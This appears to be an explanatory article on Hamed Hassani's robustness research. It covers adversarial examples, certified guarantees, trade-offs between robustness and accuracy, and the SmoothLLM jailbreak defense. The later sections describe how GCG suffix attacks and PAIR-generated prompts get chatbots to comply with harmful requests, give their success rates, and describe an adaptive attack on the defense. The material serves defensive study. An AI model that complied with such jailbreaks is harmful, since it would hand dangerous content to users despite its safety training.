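# Hamed Hassani on robustness guarantees, SmoothLLM and jailbreaking robots

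## Who is Hamed Hassani, and what is a robustness guarantee?

Hamed Hassani is an associate professor of electrical and systems engineering at the University of Pennsylvania. He works on the mathematics of machine learning, and much of his research concerns robustness, which is whether a trained system keeps behaving correctly when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. He and his colleagues have studied image classifiers that can be fooled by barely visible changes, chatbots whose safety training can be bypassed with certain prompts, and robots controlled by language models. Many of the results are guarantees. A robustness guarantee is a proof that, if certain assumptions hold, a system will behave in a specified way on a whole class of inputs, including inputs that nobody has tried.

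### Career and collaborators

Hassani studied electrical engineering and mathematics at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, then did a doctorate at EPFL in Lausanne in coding theory, the study of how to send messages reliably over noisy channels. His thesis, *Polarization and Spatial Coupling* (2013), analyzed two techniques that had given engineers their first efficient codes to reach capacity, the highest rate at which reliable communication is possible, on a wide range of channels. He found that polar codes, which are built using polarization, still perform well under coarse rounding but approach capacity slowly compared with the best possible codes. He also applied spatial coupling to computer science and proved new bounds on the point at which certain random problems stop having solutions. According to EPFL's *Hamed Hassani wins the 2014 Thomas M. Cover Dissertation Award* (2014),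 Nicolas Macris and Rüdiger Urbanke supervised the thesis, which was the first to win that award from the IEEE Information Theory Society.

In a theorem about a code, the guarantee is that if the noise follows a stated law, the receiver will almost always recover the message. The guarantees in Hassani's later work have the same form but deal with a different source of error. Channel noise in the standard theory is random, whereas an attacker on a machine learning system looks for the disturbance that does the most damage.

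According to his curriculum vitae, Hassani was a postdoctoral researcher in machine learning at ETH Zürich from 2014 to 2016, spent the first half of 2017 at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, and joined Penn that July as an assistant professor. Penn promoted him in 2023, and he holds secondary appointments in computer science and in statistics. Since June 2025 he has also been a visiting faculty researcher at Google Research in New York.

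Hassani often writes with George Pappas, a professor in the same department, and Alexander Robey, their former doctoral student, whom they advised jointly. Robey dates his doctoral work from August 2018 to August 2024. His dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), begins with image classifiers and ends with chatbots, and the group's interests shifted in a similar way. *SmoothLLM* (2023), a defense for chatbots, lists Robey, Eric Wong, Hassani and Pappas as authors, in that order. Robey is also first author of the 2024 paper on RoboPAIR, an automated attack on robots controlled by a language model.

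Nearly all of this is joint work, so little of it can be credited to Hassani alone. Hassani was one of five authors on a 2021 paper for which, by Robey's account, Robey and Luiz Chamon formulated the problem and proved the technical results together, and Robey alone ran the experiments. The first author on papers of this sort is usually the student who did most of the work, and the supervisors come last, but some of the more theoretical papers list authors alphabetically. A result therefore belongs to all the coauthors, and an opinion is Hassani's only if he voiced it or put his name to it.

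### An attack on an image

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described inputs with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" that make a neural network give a wrong answer, often with high confidence. For example, a computer stores a photograph of a cat from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny color pictures in ten classes, as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. If an attacker raises or lowers each number by at most 8, the limit Robey uses for this collection, a person still sees a cat, but the classifier may output "frog". The pattern of changes is an adversarial perturbation, usually written δ, and the set of all patterns within the limit is the perturbation set, Δ.

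Ordinary training adjusts a model f to make its average loss small, where the loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how badly the model does on an image x whose correct label is y. To account for the attacker, one replaces that loss with the worst-case loss, the largest value of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) over every δ in Δ. Adversarial training then looks for the model parameters θ that solve

**minimize over θ: E [ maximum over δ in Δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]**

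where E is the average over the data. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made this min-max problem its central object. The inner maximization is the attacker's problem and the outer minimization the defender's. Neither has a meaning until someone has written down Δ, and for that reason the paper starts with a precise definition of the attacks a model should resist.

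The inner problem is the hard part. The usual procedure computes, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, takes a small step in that direction, pulls the result back inside Δ if it has left, and repeats. The program then updates the model on the perturbed image. Robey points out that a neural network's loss, as a function of δ, has many local maxima, so the procedure may stop at a perturbation that is bad but not the worst. It therefore gives a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do, while a guarantee needs an upper bound. Adversarial training produces models that resist known attacks well but are somewhat less accurate on ordinary images, and it does not by itself prove anything about attacks the search failed to find.

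Randomized smoothing is one way to get a proof. The defender makes many copies of the photograph, adds random noise to each, and takes a majority vote over the model's answers. If an attacker shifts the photograph slightly, the noisy copies of the shifted picture are distributed much like those of the original, so the vote shares cannot change much, and "cat" still wins if it led by a wide enough margin. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general form of this argument, which combines a measure of distance between two noise distributions with a rule that converts the size of the majority into a distance within which the outcome cannot change. The rule holds for any yes-or-no function, so the defender does not need to know how the model works internally. In the best-known version, by Cohen and colleagues, the noise is Gaussian. If 90 percent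 of all possible noisy copies would be classified as "cat", no change shorter than about 1.28 times the standard deviation of the noise can overturn the vote.

### An attack on a chatbot

Developers train chatbots to act in accordance with human values and intentions, which is called alignment. An aligned chatbot will refuse a request for bomb-making instructions. Robey and colleagues show a chatbot complying with the same request when it is followed by a string of odd-looking characters chosen by a search program. A prompt that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse is called a jailbreak.

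The usual measure is the attack success rate. A tester attaches an attack to each harmful request on a list, sends them to the model and calculates the share of replies that fulfill the request. Robey and colleagues list several judges used to decide which replies do so: a search for a telltale opening phrase, a second language model, human raters, and classifiers trained for the purpose. The rate depends on the requests, the attack and the judge, so two laboratories can get different rates for the same model.

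The chatbot case is also looser than the image case because "a small change" has an obvious numerical meaning for a photograph but not for a prompt. Adding one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete paraphrase can preserve it. The basic idea of smoothing still applies, and SmoothLLM uses it by randomly altering characters instead of adding noise to pixels.

### What a guarantee consists of

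A robustness guarantee, or certificate, has four parts, and the smoothed photograph of the cat can serve to show them.

The guarantee covers a class of inputs, here every picture within a certain distance of the original. It generally does not cover a rotated cat, or a cat with a sticker across its face, because those pictures lie outside that distance. The property it guarantees is that the vote stays the same. If the smoothed classifier mistook the original cat for a frog, the certificate guarantees only that it will make the same mistake on every picture within that distance. Researchers therefore count only the test images on which the answer is both correct and certified.

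The certificate is also probabilistic, because no computer can examine all possible noisy copies. The defender estimates the size of the majority from a sample, so the certificate holds with, say, 99.9 percent confidence. It also assumes that the noise follows the stated distribution, that the attacker cannot influence the random draws, and that the system in use is the one analyzed in the proof.

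A test score lacks most of this. Suppose a defended chatbot withstands all of 100 attempted jailbreaks. If the attempts are a random sample from a larger pool, the attacks in that pool have a success rate below about 3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That bound doesn't cover an adaptive attack, in which an attacker studies the defense and designs a new prompt to get around it, because the new prompt isn't drawn from the pool. A certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they stay inside its class.

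An experiment can still be better evidence than a theorem. A guarantee can be correct but nearly useless because it covers a tiny class of cases or its assumptions fail in practice, while an experiment at least tests the system as it actually runs. Robey and colleagues offer both for SmoothLLM. They report measured attack success rates for four kinds of jailbreak, and separately give a formula for the probability that the defense blocks an attack, based on a simplifying assumption about how fragile the attack strings are. The measured rates and calculated probabilities can look alike, but they support different conclusions.

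### Guarantees in the other research

Hassani's work outside security follows the same pattern, and there the effect of a failed assumption is sometimes easy to calculate.

One line of Hassani's work concerns submodular functions, which have diminishing returns. For example, a tenth sensor in a building adds less coverage than the same sensor would have added as the second. Finding the best choice generally takes too much computation, so theorists prove that an algorithm achieves at least a fixed fraction of the optimum. *Stochastic Conditional Gradient Methods* (Mokhtari, Hassani and Karbasi, 2018) covers the case where the algorithm sees only noisy estimates of the function's slope. Its method averages those estimates over time and solves a simple linear problem at each step. On average it reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, about 63 percent, minus an error ε that shrinks with more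 samples. Hassani and two co-authors had proved a fraction of one half in 2017, and known hardness results rule out any fraction better than 1 − 1/e. The 63 percent figure assumes that adding more never lowers the function's value. Without that assumption, the proved fraction falls to 1/e, about 37 percent, and requires a further condition on the permitted choices.

Another line is federated learning, in which phones or other devices train a shared model together while their data stay where they are. Communication is the bottleneck, so in Reisizadeh, Mokhtari and colleagues' *FedPAQ* (2019), each device trains on its own for a while before reporting, only some devices take part in each round, and they send rounded-off updates. For the non-convex losses typical of neural networks, the paper proves that T training steps need only on the order of √T rounds of communication, so four times the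 training takes twice the communication. The method still approaches a stationary point, where the slope of the loss is zero, at the standard rate, though a stationary point is not necessarily the best model. The proof assumes that all devices draw their data from the same distribution, which is seldom true of different people's phones.

The most recent line of work, conformal prediction, replaces a single answer with a set of answers. The method measures how poorly the true answers fit a model's predictions on held-out cases, uses those measurements to set a threshold, and includes in the set every answer that fits no worse than the threshold. The user picks an error rate α, and the set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α however good or bad the model is, though a bad model produces large sets. The guarantee requires new cases to come from the same source as the held-out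 ones, and an attacker who selects the case would violate that condition.

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) proposed a max-min rule for how a cautious decision maker should use such a set. The decision maker finds the worst result each action could have for any answer in the set, then takes the action whose worst result is best. A doctor with two diagnoses still open would choose the treatment that does tolerably under both. With probability at least 1 − α, the outcome is no worse than a level the method computes in advance. They also proved that, with well-designed sets, no other policy can achieve a higher average level under the same safety constraint.

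The probability in that result is an average over all cases. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026), which Hassani also co-wrote, explains why this can mislead. Suppose there are 1,000 patients and α is 5 percent. If 40 of the 100 patients who have surgery fall below the stated level, but only 10 of the other 900 do, the total is 50 failures in 1,000. The guarantee holds even though surgery failed 40 percent of the time. The newer method requires the 1 − α to hold separately for each action. This is harder to arrange because the prediction sets determine which patients receive each action, and therefore which patients each guarantee has to cover. The resulting policy is provably safe for every action on a finite list, but no longer provably the best of the safe policies.

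## What does robustness cost, and can the cost be reduced?

The accuracy a model loses on ordinary data through adversarial training could be due to flawed training methods, or it could be unavoidable even with unlimited data and computing power. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) answered this question for linear regression in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, because that setting is simple enough to calculate the error on both ordinary and adversarial data exactly.

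### The trade-off in linear regression

In their model, an input x is a list of p independent standard Gaussian numbers. The output is y = ⟨x, θ₀⟩ + w, where ⟨x, θ₀⟩ is the sum of the inputs weighted by the true coefficients θ₀, and w is Gaussian noise with variance σ². A predictor with coefficients θ guesses ⟨x, θ⟩. Its error, r = y − ⟨x, θ⟩, is Gaussian with mean zero and variance

**s² = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖²**

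where ‖·‖ is ordinary length. The standard risk, meaning the average squared error on clean inputs, is therefore s².

Now let an attacker add a perturbation δ of length at most ε to the input. The error becomes r − ⟨δ, θ⟩. A vector of length ε can change ⟨δ, θ⟩ by at most ε‖θ‖, and the attacker achieves this by pointing δ along θ or directly against it, whichever makes the error larger. The worst squared error is thus (|r| + ε‖θ‖)². The average size of a Gaussian error with variance s² is s√(2/π), so multiplying out the square and averaging gives

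**adversarial risk = s² + 2ε‖θ‖s√(2/π) + ε²‖θ‖²**

The two extra terms grow with ‖θ‖, because large coefficients amplify whatever the attacker does. Shrinking the coefficients reduces the amplification but also moves the predictor away from the truth. With σ = 1, ‖θ₀‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the formulas give:

| Coefficients | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| True values, θ₀ | 1 | 2.05 |
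| Half the true values | 1.25 | 1.76 |
| Zero | 2 | 2 |

Under attack, the true coefficients θ₀ do slightly worse than a predictor that always outputs zero. Multiplying θ₀ by about 0.52 gives the lowest adversarial risk.

Javanmard and colleagues proved that every optimal compromise between the two risks is a scaled-down version of θ₀. The formulas assume that the data distribution is fully known, so more data or computing power cannot remove the conflict. However, the result compares only linear predictors.

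### The amount of data and the size of the model

In practice the trainer has n examples and must estimate p coefficients. Javanmard and colleagues worked out the risks of adversarially trained models when n and p are both large and their ratio is fixed. They proved that as the number of examples per coefficient increases, adversarial training approaches the optimal compromise.

When data are scarce, adversarial training can even improve accuracy on clean inputs. In their curves, when there are fewer examples than coefficients, standard risk falls as the training attacker gets stronger, up to a moderate strength. With ten examples per coefficient, the benefit almost vanishes and standard risk soon rises as the attacker gets stronger. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) helps explain this by connecting adversarial training to parameter shrinkage, a standard remedy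 for fitting the noise in a small sample. Once there is enough data to estimate the coefficients well, shrinking them mostly adds error.

Linear regression has one parameter for each input variable, so one cannot study model size separately from the number of inputs. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) separates them with random features models, which are two-layer neural networks in which the first layer is random and fixed and only the second is trained. One can add parameters to these models without changing the data.

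The largest models had the lowest error in the main example when there was no attacker, but very large models were often worse than smaller ones under attack. When the attacker could add a perturbation of length 1 or more, adversarially trained models of every size did worse than always predicting zero. A perturbation of length 1 is not large compared with an input of 100 standard Gaussian numbers, which has a typical length of about 10.

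This seems to conflict with other theorems, which show that a model needs many parameters to fit its training data both exactly and smoothly. Hassani and Javanmard reply that a robust model may not need an exact fit, since a smaller model can miss some training points and still be less sensitive to perturbations. But their theorem concerns a network with a random first layer, so it does not establish that larger networks are less robust when training adjusts every layer.

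### Why rare classes pay more

For classification, the trade-off depends on how common each class is. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, studied two Gaussian clouds of points with the same spread, centered at μ and −μ. The attacker may move any point by up to ε, which is less than the length of μ.

They proved that the best classifier under attack is the same as the best classifier without an attack when each center is moved ε closer to the midpoint. If the classes are equally common, moving the centers doesn't change the boundary, which lies halfway between them. The same classifier is therefore optimal with and without an attack, though the attack still causes more errors.

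If one class is rarer, making the classifier robust moves the boundary. Bringing the centers together makes the clouds overlap more, so a point's position is weaker evidence of its class and the classifier should rely more on which class is common. Suppose the classes have unit variance and centers at 1 and −1 on a line, the class centered at 1 makes up 20 percent of the data, and ε = 0.5. The best ordinary classifier assigns a point to the rare class if it lies above 0.69. The best robust classifier does so only above 1.39, which is beyond the rare class's center.

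That change lowers the average error rate under attack from 20.8 to 18.6 percent but raises the average error rate on clean data from 11.2 to 13.7 percent. The rare class's error rate on clean data rises much more, from 38 to 65 percent.

Unlike the regression result, this one covers every classifier, including deep networks, as long as the data are Gaussian in the way described. The effect can be more drastic with three classes. Dobriban and colleagues give an example where 30 percent of the data are in a middle class, and a classifier that never predicts that class has a lower error rate under attack than the best ordinary classifier. They also show that a tiny change in the problem can abruptly change the best robust classifier.

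The same conflict appears in linear-quadratic control, where a controller steers a system while keeping a quadratic cost low. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* that guarding against worst-case disturbances reduces performance only slightly if the system is easy to steer in every direction. Hassani co-authored that paper and *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2021), which contains related bounds for estimating a system's state from noisy measurements.

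### Putting a cap on the loss

If the trade-off is unavoidable, a trainer can at least decide how much clean accuracy to give up. A common approach is to add the clean loss to the adversarial loss with a fixed weight, but it is hard to know in advance which weight will produce the desired balance. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, instead minimized the worst-case loss subject to a cap c on the clean loss:

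**minimize over θ: E [ maximum over δ in Δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ], subject to E [ ℓ(f(x), y) ] ≤ c**

The inner maximum is usually the difficult part. One can rewrite it by giving each training example a number t and requiring that ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ≤ t for every δ in Δ. The smallest such t is the maximum. The problem is called "semi-infinite" because it now has infinitely many constraints, one for each perturbation.

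The next step uses duality to replace the constraints with weights. Each perturbation gets a nonnegative weight, and the weights for one example add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. One can then average the loss over the distribution that makes this average largest, instead of searching for a single worst perturbation. Under a mild condition on the loss, Robey and colleagues found a formula for a distribution that maximizes the average. It gives zero weight to perturbations whose loss is below a cutoff and weights the rest in proportion to how far their loss exceeds it.

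The right cutoff is hard to compute, so their algorithm, DALE, sets it to zero and samples perturbations roughly in proportion to their loss. It searches in the usual small steps but adds random noise to each one. Another weight enforces the cap. It rises while the clean loss is above c, giving clean images more influence on training, and falls once the loss is below c.

In the 2021 experiments with DALE on CIFAR-10, a model with ordinary training classified 94.0 percent of clean images correctly but almost none under attack. Standard adversarial training scored 83.8 percent on clean images and 48.1 percent under attack. DALE scored 85.0 and 50.1 percent with a cap of 0.8, and 86.0 and 48.4 percent with a tighter cap of 0.5. Both DALE results were better than standard adversarial training on both measures, but clean accuracy was still at least eight points lower than with ordinary training.

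The accompanying theorem states that, given enough data, the training problem has a solution whose clean loss on new data exceeds the cap by only a small sampling error. It assumes that the trainer solves the problem exactly, which no one can ensure for a deep network. The theorem therefore supports the method but doesn't guarantee the clean loss of any particular trained model.

### Ignoring a small share of perturbations

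One can reduce the cost much further by requiring a model to withstand most perturbations instead of all of them, as Robey, Chamon and colleagues did in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022). One picks a distribution over Δ, such as the uniform one, and a tolerance ρ. The model fails on an image only if a randomly drawn perturbation causes an error with probability greater than ρ. For a general loss, the method replaces the maximum over Δ with the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ.

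That number is hard to optimize directly, so the training algorithm minimizes an upper bound on it, the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations. This average is called conditional value at risk, and investors use it to measure the risk of large losses. The algorithm estimates it from randomly sampled perturbations, without having to search for the worst one.

Robey and colleagues proved that for two Gaussian classes and linear classifiers, the trade-off between probabilistic robustness and accuracy disappears in high dimensions. For any fixed ρ between 0 and one half, however small, the gap between the best probabilistically robust risk and the best standard risk shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of dimensions d grows. If ρ is exactly zero, which is full adversarial robustness, the gap does not shrink to zero.

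This is because a perturbation affects a linear classifier only through its component perpendicular to the decision boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, a random perturbation typically has about 1/55 of its length in that direction, while an attacker can put the full length there.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 showed the same difference. The table gives the 2022 results as percentages of test images, and the middle column is the percentage on which the model withstood at least 99 percent of random perturbations.

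| Training method | Clean images | Random perturbations | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 79.2 | 1.3 |
| Standard adversarial | 84.4 | 82.3 | 47.1 |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.8 | 88.6 | 0.7 |

The new method kept nearly all the clean accuracy and did best on random perturbations, but against an attacker it was no better than ordinary training. It suits disturbances that nobody chooses, such as sensor noise. For some learning problems, it also provably needs far fewer examples than full adversarial robustness does.

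Under this definition, a model can misclassify the original photograph and still count as robust on it, provided that errors fill no more than a share ρ of the surrounding region, because a single point has no volume. The definition also requires choosing a distribution of perturbations, and a model that is robust under one distribution may not be robust under another.

### Giving the attacker a different objective

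Some of the cost may come from how adversarial training simulates the attacker. Gradient methods can't optimize the number of errors directly, because the error on each example jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful gradient. Training therefore uses a smooth surrogate, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argued that the surrogate works for the defender but not for the attacker.

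A suitable surrogate loss is never smaller than the error it replaces, so lowering it limits the number of errors. An attacker who raises it, however, may not cause any errors. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two perturbations. The first leaves the correct class with probability 0.11, one other class with 0.09 and the remaining eight with 0.10 each. The model still classifies the input correctly, but with low confidence, and the loss is about 2.2. The second perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51. The model is now wrong, but the loss is only about 0.7. An attacker who maximizes the loss therefore picks the first perturbation, even though only the second causes an error.

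The remedy is to have the attacker maximize the margin, the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. A positive margin always means an error. The attack, called BETA (for "best targeted attack"), searches separately for the perturbation that most favors each wrong class, then keeps the one with the largest margin. If the largest margin isn't positive, no perturbation in Δ can cause an error. The defender still minimizes cross-entropy on the perturbed image. Because the two sides now optimize different quantities, the game is no longer zero-sum.

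Like the usual search, BETA can stop at a local maximum, so it doesn't certify robustness either. It also needs one search per wrong class, which is manageable for ten classes but takes a lot of computation for a thousand.

In the experiments, BETA helped most clearly with robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks partway through training and then declines. With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy against a common attack fell from a peak of 46.7 percent to 39.9 percent at the end of training. With BETA, it fell only from 45.7 to 45.4 percent. Robey and colleagues conclude that the wrong surrogate causes the overfitting. The difference was smaller against another attack, APGD, where accuracy with standard training fell only from 44.4 to 42.6 percent. The two methods also give about the same robustness if the best version of the model is saved during training.

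BETA was also useful for testing. On leading models of the time, its estimates of robust accuracy came within 0.2 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that uses many more steps. Even the best of those models, from 2023, correctly classified only about 70.7 percent of CIFAR-10 images when attacks could change each color value by at most 8.

### Weather, lighting and other large changes

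Snow on a road sign can change thousands of pixels by large amounts, so a guarantee for small perturbations does not cover it. Robey devotes the second part of his dissertation to such changes. In model-based robust training, a neural network G first learns from example images how a condition such as snow or brightness alters a picture. The trainer then replaces x + δ with G(x, δ), where δ might set the amount of snow. The classifier is trained on the settings where it performs worst.

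Domain generalization is a related problem in which a classifier learns from several sources of data and has to work on a new one. For example, a classifier trained on tissue slides from a few hospitals may be used on slides from another hospital that stains them differently. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021), by Robey, Pappas and Hassani, uses a learned network to make a slide from one hospital look as if it came from another, and requires the classifier to classify both versions the same way. The method assumes that the hospitals differ only in ways the network can imitate. Robey's dissertation also includes a weaker requirement, similar to probabilistic robustness, under which the classifier should do well on a new source with a chosen probability instead of on every possible source.

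A certificate is possible here too. A verification program can treat G and the classifier as one large network and try to prove that the answer stays the same for every δ in a given range. Curved functions inside the network make this difficult, so the program encloses them between straight lines and tightens the lines where the bounds are too loose. A successful proof covers every picture G can produce in that range, but not real snow that looks different from G's snow.

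Rare classes are also at a disadvantage with these changes. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (2022), Allan Zhou, Hassani, Chelsea Finn and colleagues found that a network that learns to disregard lighting or background on common classes does so much less reliably on classes with few examples, even when training compensates for the imbalance. Generating altered images of the rare classes with a learned model of the variation improved the results.

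## How does SmoothLLM defend a chatbot, and what does its guarantee cover?

SmoothLLM started from an observation about GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the leading automated jailbreaking attack on chatbots in 2023. GCG is a search program that adds a string of nonsense characters, called a suffix, to the end of a harmful request. Robey and colleagues found that randomly changing a small percentage of a suffix's characters often cut the attack's success rate by more than a factor of ten.

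### The algorithm

A defender does not know whether a prompt contains a suffix, or where it begins, so SmoothLLM alters the whole prompt. It adapts randomized smoothing to text and works as a wrapper around an existing model:

1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. Randomly alter q percent of the characters in each copy. An insertion adds a random character after each chosen one, a swap replaces each chosen character, and a patch replaces one unbroken run of characters.
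3. Send every copy to the model, and have a judge label each answer as jailbroken or not.
4. Take a vote. The result is "jailbroken" if the share of jailbroken answers exceeds a threshold γ, normally one half.
5. Return a randomly chosen answer that agrees with the vote.

Because of the last step, SmoothLLM never blocks a prompt outright. It returns the kind of response that most copies get, whether a refusal or an answer, so if seven of ten copies get bomb-making instructions, the user gets them too.

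The same rule lets ordinary questions through. The simplest judge only checks for refusal phrases such as "I cannot", so it labels any helpful answer as jailbroken. If most of the answers are helpful, the majority vote is also "jailbroken", and the user gets one of the helpful answers. But the model was answering a version of the question with typos in it, which can make the answer worse.

### Four requirements and how SmoothLLM met them

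Robey and colleagues proposed four requirements for any defense against jailbreaks. It should stop the attack, in tests and provably, even when the attacker adapts to it. It should keep the model useful, since a defense could otherwise succeed by refusing every request. It should be efficient, which rules out retraining the model, and it should work with any model, including commercial ones that outsiders can only query.

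SmoothLLM greatly reduced the success rate of GCG, the attack it was designed for. Without a defense, GCG succeeded on 98 percent of harmful requests to Vicuna and about 51 percent of those to Llama 2, two open models of the time. With swaps and more than six copies, both rates fell below 1 percent. Using two copies, which takes one more query than an undefended model needs, cut them to 13.9 and 3.1 percent when q was 10 percent. Suffixes made on Vicuna also worked on some commercial models. SmoothLLM reduced those rates to below 1 percent too, but the reported figure for each model is the best from a range of settings.

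Attacks in ordinary language were harder to stop. PAIR, which Hassani co-developed, uses one language model to write and revise readable jailbreak attempts against another, so testing a defense only on nonsense strings leaves out a large class of attacks. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, from the paper's 2024 revision, with ten copies and q = 5 percent. The perplexity filter is a simpler defense that rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability.

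| Attack | Defense | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 58 | 2 | 34 | 1 |
| GCG | Perplexity filter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| PAIR | None | 82 | 4 | 76 | 50 |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81 | 4 | 15 | 43 |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47 | 1 | 12 | 25 |

SmoothLLM was no better than the filter against nonsense suffixes. It was the best of the tested defenses against PAIR, but it cut PAIR's success rate only by about half on Vicuna and GPT-4.

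SmoothLLM reduced performance on ordinary inputs by more than Robey and colleagues suggest in their summary. With q = 5 percent and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7 to 70.3 percent with patches and to 64.3 percent with swaps, which had protected best against GCG. On OpenBookQA, a science test, it fell from 33.8 to about 25 percent. Robey and colleagues describe the two OpenBookQA scores as close, but each question has four options, so the defended model did no better than guessing.

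GCG needs about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix, while SmoothLLM typically uses fewer than 20 per prompt. On the blog DebugML, the researchers called SmoothLLM "a cheap defense for an expensive attack". That comparison favors the defender because it counts only one prompt. SmoothLLM runs its extra queries on every prompt, including harmless ones, while an attacker can generate a suffix once and try it on several models.

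Robey and colleagues made more modest claims for SmoothLLM over time. In the 2023 preprint, they presented it as the first algorithm designed to mitigate jailbreaks and emphasized attack success rates below 1 percent and provable guarantees. In the 2024 revision, they added tests against more attacks and described the results on GCG and PAIR as matching or surpassing the state of the art. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, they call it "an algorithm" that offers "improved robustness", acknowledge a "small, though non-negligible" loss of nominal performance, and do not mention a guarantee.

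### The guarantee

Suppose that one altered copy gets a harmless answer with probability α. SmoothLLM alters the copies independently, so counting harmless answers is like counting heads in N tosses of a biased coin. With γ at one half, the defense succeeds if at least half of the answers are harmless:

**probability of success = sum over t from ⌈N/2⌉ to N of C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ**

where ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. The formula gives:

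| α | 10 copies | 20 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 83% | 87% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 24% |

Voting amplifies whichever outcome is more likely for a single copy, so adding copies strengthens the defense if α is above one half and weakens it if α is below.

A higher threshold makes the defense more likely to succeed. With ten copies and γ = 0.9, the vote is "jailbroken" only if all ten answers are, so one harmless answer is enough to block the attack. At α = 0.4, this raises the probability of success from 37 to 99.4 percent. But SmoothLLM would then also refuse an ordinary question if the chatbot refused just one of its ten copies.

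To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning the attack fails if at least k of the suffix's characters change and works otherwise. Under this assumption, α is the probability that the random alterations change at least k characters in the suffix.

For example, the average attacked prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, of which 96 were the suffix. Suppose k is 8. With q = 10 percent, SmoothLLM swaps 16 characters, and about nine of them fall in the suffix on average. The chance that at least eight suffix characters change is about 80 percent, so ten copies stop the attack about 99 percent of the time. With q = 5 percent, SmoothLLM swaps only eight characters, and all eight would have to fall in the suffix. That happens about 1 percent of the time, so the calculated protection practically disappears. The defender has to set q high enough to stop the attack,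 but every increase in q makes ordinary prompts harder to read.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee's main weakness is that it depends on k, a property of the attack that a defender cannot measure before the attack exists. Randomized smoothing for images avoids this problem because its certificate covers every sufficiently small change, however the attacker found it. The same argument would cover a prompt with a few characters changed, but a GCG attacker adds about a hundred characters.

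The k-unstable assumption is also very strong if taken literally. It requires the attack to fail with every string of the same length that differs from the suffix in at least k places. If two suffixes of the same length differ in at least k places and both work on the same request, neither is k-unstable. This matters little for the calculation, since random typos will almost never turn one working suffix into another. Suffixes that still work after many typos would be a more serious problem.

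Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested for that. They altered increasing numbers of characters in GCG and PAIR attacks on small versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate fell quickly at first and then leveled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with swaps, the fitted curve was

**attack success rate ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013**

so about 1.3 percent of attempts would succeed however many characters changed. With patches the floor was about 4 percent. PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly and leveled off higher, which makes sense because a readable argument still has its meaning after a few typos.

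They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one, (k, ε)-unstable, under which an attack may still succeed after k or more changes to the suffix, but with probability at most ε. α is then at least (1 − ε) times the probability of k or more changes, and the voting formula stays the same. In their example, an organization accepts ε = 0.05. The fitted curve falls below 5 percent at six changes, so k is 6, and ten copies are enough to certify that the defense succeeds with probability at least 95 percent. Their formula also correctly counts the ways changes can fall in the suffix, which the formula in the 2024 revision of *SmoothLLM* miscounts.

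This is more realistic, but it makes the certificate depend on data about known attacks. The curve is also an average over many suffixes, while the voting formula needs a bound for each one. Suppose altered suffixes succeed 5 percent of the time on average. If every suffix has a 5 percent chance, a vote among ten copies stops nearly all of them. But if 5 suffixes in 100 always succeed after being altered and the other 95 never do, the average is the same, and adding copies does not stop those 5.

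The original and revised guarantees cover only attacks that use a suffix, so neither applies to PAIR, where the whole prompt is the attack. Both also treat the judge's label as correct, so a harmful answer that the judge mistakes for a refusal counts as a successful defense.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defense. Robey and colleagues did test an adaptive attack. GCG needs gradients, which it cannot compute through SmoothLLM because changing characters alters how the model divides the text into tokens, the chunks it reads. The team therefore built a stand-in that alters tokens instead of characters, and ran GCG against it. These attacks were no stronger against SmoothLLM than those made for an undefended model. This is useful evidence, but the defenders designed the test themselves, and the attacks may have failed because the stand-in was a poor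 copy. Attacks such as PAIR need no gradients, so they can target SmoothLLM itself.

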